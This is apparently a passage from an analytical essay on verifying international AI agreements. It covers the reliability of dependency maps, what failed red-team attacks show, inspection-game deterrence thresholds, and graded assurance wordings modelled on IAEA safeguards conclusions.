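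Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a mistake might as easily have made the calculated risk too high as too low. When the calculated figure is extremely low, however, the true risk can be much further above it than below it. A figure of 0.1 per cent can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points, but too low by almost 100.

They also give a real example of a flawed safety argument. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found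 a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues argue that safety arguments are not hopeless even though any of them might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything rests on a mistake. If a second team with its own map has a 50 per cent chance of catching whatever the first team missed, the 5 per cent falls to 2.5 per cent. Multiplying 5 per cent by 5 per cent would give 0.25 per cent, but that assumes the teams have no blind spots in common.

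### Where the 5 per cent could come from

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the final answer is almost proportional to it. A real figure would have to come from evidence about how often similar maps omit something important.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. They cite a statistical model of biomedical journals in which 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. They treat such rates as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But an error in a medical paper is quite different from a missing dependency in a map, so this evidence is only loosely relevant.

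The comparisons between teams are closer to the problem, and they suggest a much higher figure. If a shared dependency is about as hard to find as a typical failure in the antibiotic process, one team has roughly a 66 per cent chance of missing it. The ammonia results are more hopeful, since no team missed the worst accidents. A shared dependency is as serious as those accidents but probably less familiar, so the chance of missing it may be somewhere between the two results, and 5 per cent looks optimistic for one team working alone.

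Planting dependencies for a team to find gives an estimate of that team's miss rate. A team that finds 19 of 20 has missed 5 per cent, but with so few planted, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The miss rate applies to each dependency separately, so if the scheme has three real ones, all as hard to find as the planted ones, a team with a 5 per cent miss rate has a 14 per cent chance of overlooking at least one.

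Designers who instead ask an experienced engineer for a number will get an estimate based on few past verification schemes. Strigini considers it more reasonable to trust experts who say that a system *won't* be as reliable as required, because they may well have seen such failures. An engineer who has seen several maps turn out wrong has good reason to doubt a new one, but not to claim that 95 per cent of maps are sound.

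Until better evidence exists, designers can report the result for several assumed chances of an omitted shared cause. If that chance is 1, 5 or 20 per cent, the chance that a violation escapes is about 1.1, 5.1 or 20.1 per cent. Readers can then see that the main uncertainty is in the map rather than in the layers.

### What failed attacks show

Testing gives a different kind of evidence, because a tester may stumble on a weakness that nobody put on the map. Suppose that n attacks all fail. If each had a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of n failures is approximately:

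p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can conclude only that the death rate is probably below 3 per cent.

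| Attacks, all of which failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Thirty failed attacks are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 10 per cent. The designers would need about 3,000 failed attacks to support the map's figure of 0.1 per cent by testing alone.

The bound applies to the success rate and doesn't limit how many future attacks will succeed. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn against treating 3 as an upper limit on the number of future events. If the true rate is 10 per cent, for example, 30 more attacks would produce more than three successes about 35 per cent of the time.

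The designers' beliefs before the test also matter, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose the designers think there is an even chance that the equipment has a certain weakness. If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of exploiting the weakness when it exists, 30 failed attacks reduce the probability that it exists from 50 to about 4 per cent. If the testers know little about that kind of weakness and each attack has only a 1 per cent chance, 30 failed attacks reduce the probability only to about 43 per cent. Failed attacks are therefore good evidence only against weaknesses that the testers would probably find.

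### Why the testers may not represent a state

The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent and representative of the attacks the designers fear. Thirty attempts by one team with the same tools and ideas are not independent, because anything the team has overlooked will be missing from all 30.

A state could have better attacks than any hired team. Suppose 30 test attacks have failed, but only a fifth of the attacks that a state might choose resemble them. The tests limit the success rate to about 10 per cent for that fifth but set no limit for the rest, which might always work. The upper bound for the state's attacks is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100, or 82 per cent. If four-fifths of the state's attacks resembled the tests, the bound would still be 28 per cent.

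A state also chooses its attack deliberately. A 10 per cent success rate averaged over many attacks could mean that each attack sometimes works, or that one in ten always works and the others never do. In the second case, a state that has practised in private would use the one that works.

For the same reason, success by a weak attacker is much more informative than failure. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes Eligible Receiver 97, a classified American exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on critical infrastructure and military networks. The team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, and still found the defences inadequate. Nobody needed to repeat the exercise with a more capable opponent to know there was a problem. If the team had failed, the exercise would not have shown what a foreign intelligence agency could do.

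*Red teams*, which attack a system to test it, may lack some of the skills they need. According to *AI Integrity*, traditional security teams are good at breaking into networks but typically know little about attacks on machine learning. Machine learning specialists may not know how state agencies operate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them, and that systems of several interacting AI agents are especially hard to test.

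The designers of a verification scheme can reduce these problems by recruiting several teams with different skills and giving them generous resources, insider help and the full design. They still can't be sure the tests are representative, because they don't know what a state's best attack looks like.

### Finding faults without a complete map

A dependency map can be useful without being complete. If it reveals that all three layers rely on one signing service, the designers can fix that even if they have missed other dependencies. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison doesn't list every possible policy, but it shows the sponsors of two proposals that they have no way of finding hidden chips.

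A few weeks spent mapping dependencies can bring a large benefit. Suppose a scheme has three unnoticed shared dependencies, and a state has an independent 10 per cent chance of being able to exploit each one. The chance that it can exploit at least one is about 27 per cent. If the map reveals two and the designers remove them, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

But this supports only the claim that the scheme is safer than before, not the stronger claim that it would detect a violation. The remaining 10 per cent is still a hundred times the 0.1 per cent the designers would calculate if they thought they had removed every shared dependency. Finding several faults may also make officials more confident, when it should make them wonder how many are left. The figures also depend on the state not knowing which dependencies the designers have fixed. If it knows, it can concentrate on finding the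 one that remains.

An incomplete map is therefore a good reason to change a design and a poor reason to certify it.

### Deterring a state that is unsure

The designers don't know every route, but a state that wants to cheat may be unsure which routes the other side is watching, and may decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. If so, a scheme could work without being certain to catch a cheater.

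This idea has a long history in arms control. In an *inspection game*, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides where or when to inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the first such models to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms reduction treaties during the Cold War. Inspectors can't be everywhere, so the solution is typically for the players to choose partly at random. If an inspector follows a fixed timetable, the other side can work out when it is safe to cheat. Later versions allow for false alarms and missed violations.

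Intelligence agencies would add to a cheating state's uncertainty. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices that would enforce rules on AI chips, countries can be expected to have their agencies look for violations. An agency might notice that a group of AI researchers has changed its habits, or that somebody is converting a factory into a data centre. Much of this monitoring would not appear on the designers' map, so a state could not use the map to plan around it.

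How much detection would be enough? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out an example in which two countries agree to pause AI development. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 3.2 if it secretly breaks out and succeeds. If the other side catches it in time, both resume racing and it gets 1.0. With a probability d of being caught, cheating is worth:

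1.0 × d + 3.2 × (1 − d)

This equals 2.5 when d is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. A country that expects a higher chance of being caught does better by keeping the agreement. On these figures, the three-layer scheme could have a 60 per cent chance of an omitted shared cause and still deter, because it would catch about 40 per cent of violations.

This is the strongest defence of an imperfect map, but it works only while the state knows no more than the designers about whether the map has a gap. The 40 per cent is an average over the cases with and without a gap. A state that has found the gap knows that the three layers have almost no chance of catching it, so only the risk of being caught through intelligence work or luck can still deter it.

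The 32 per cent figure also depends on what each outcome is worth, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the underlying values. If a successful breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, a state would need to expect at least an 83 per cent chance of being caught. Governments that believe advanced AI would give them a decisive advantage might well value a successful breakout that highly.

Enough monitoring to deter cheating may not protect against a country that cheats anyway, which at the 32 per cent threshold would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, more than four times what either country would be willing to pay for in Gan's example. Catching a violation also helps only if it happens in time and the other side acts on it. In the example, the time available falls from 12 months at the start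 of the pause to less than 6 after two years, because computing power keeps growing. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

States have cheated under inspection before. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. This case shows that a government can accept the risk of discovery, but it can't show how often deterrence fails, because a state that considered cheating and decided against it leaves no such record.

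### Wordings that match the evidence

Officials don't have to choose between "a violation would be detected" and saying nothing. Nuclear inspectors already use several wordings for their conclusions. For 2024, the IAEA sorted the 190 states it covered as follows:

| Conclusion | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 92 |
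| Material or other items under inspection remained in peaceful use, or left inspection as the agreement allows | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

"All" means that inspectors looked for secret material, while "declared" means that they checked what a state reported. The IAEA gives the broader conclusion only to states that have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Another 61 states had also accepted one, but they got the narrower wording because inspectors were still assessing whether they had undeclared material. The 15 states without a conclusion had an old form of agreement that gave inspectors too little basis for one.

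A verifier can also stop making a statement that it made before. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA couldn't draw a conclusion for 2025 about Iranian material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared this material earlier, but inspectors could not say that it was still in peaceful use just because they had once known where it was.

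*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and states what each level can't detect. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. They might report that they found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in that time. At the highest level, called "treaty-grade", several teams with no shared dependencies check the company continuously, inspect its hardware and try to defeat the monitoring itself. Even these auditors could miss completely new methods of evasion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

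A similar scale for dependency maps could look like this:

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "These teams found no single point of failure under these assumptions." | Each team's original map, the material it used and a written threat model | All the teams may have missed the same thing |
| "Separate teams found no remaining shared dependency, and they found most of the ones we planted." | At least four maps from different material, drawn before the teams compared notes; an estimate of what they all missed; the results for planted dependencies | Nobody may know the relevant class of attack |
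| "Attackers with these means failed n times, so attacks like theirs probably succeed less than 3/n of the time." | Independent attempts, an account of the attackers' skills and resources, and a promise to publish successes as well as failures | A state may have better attacks |
| "A state with these means would probably be caught in time, even if it knew the design." | Attacks by teams with a state's resources, a search for hidden sites, results with and without shared causes, and a reasoned allowance for omissions | Someone may invent a new way to cheat |

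Each wording needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the wordings above it. For example, four excellent maps don't show that the power meters resist tampering. Thirty failed attacks on the meters are evidence that they do, but don't make up for a map that omits the signing service. No published design for verifying AI agreements appears to have the evidence for more than the most modest wording.

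The wording about a state being caught still describes the scheme, and officials may also want to say how confident they are that a particular state is complying. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent as a confidence level that a verifier might accept. Suppose officials initially think a state has a 20 per cent chance of cheating, and that an honest state would never set off an alarm. If the scheme misses 5.1 per cent of violations, a year without alarms raises their confidence in compliance from 80 to almost 99 per cent. If it misses 60 per cent, their confidence rises only to 87 per cent. Both results depend heavily on the initial guess, so officials should state it.

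Each of these statements should also have a date and the conditions under which it lapses. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For the three-layer scheme, the conditions might include a new contractor for the signing service, a software update that reaches two layers at once, or a newly published class of attack. When one of these happens, the designers should withdraw the statement until someone rechecks the map.
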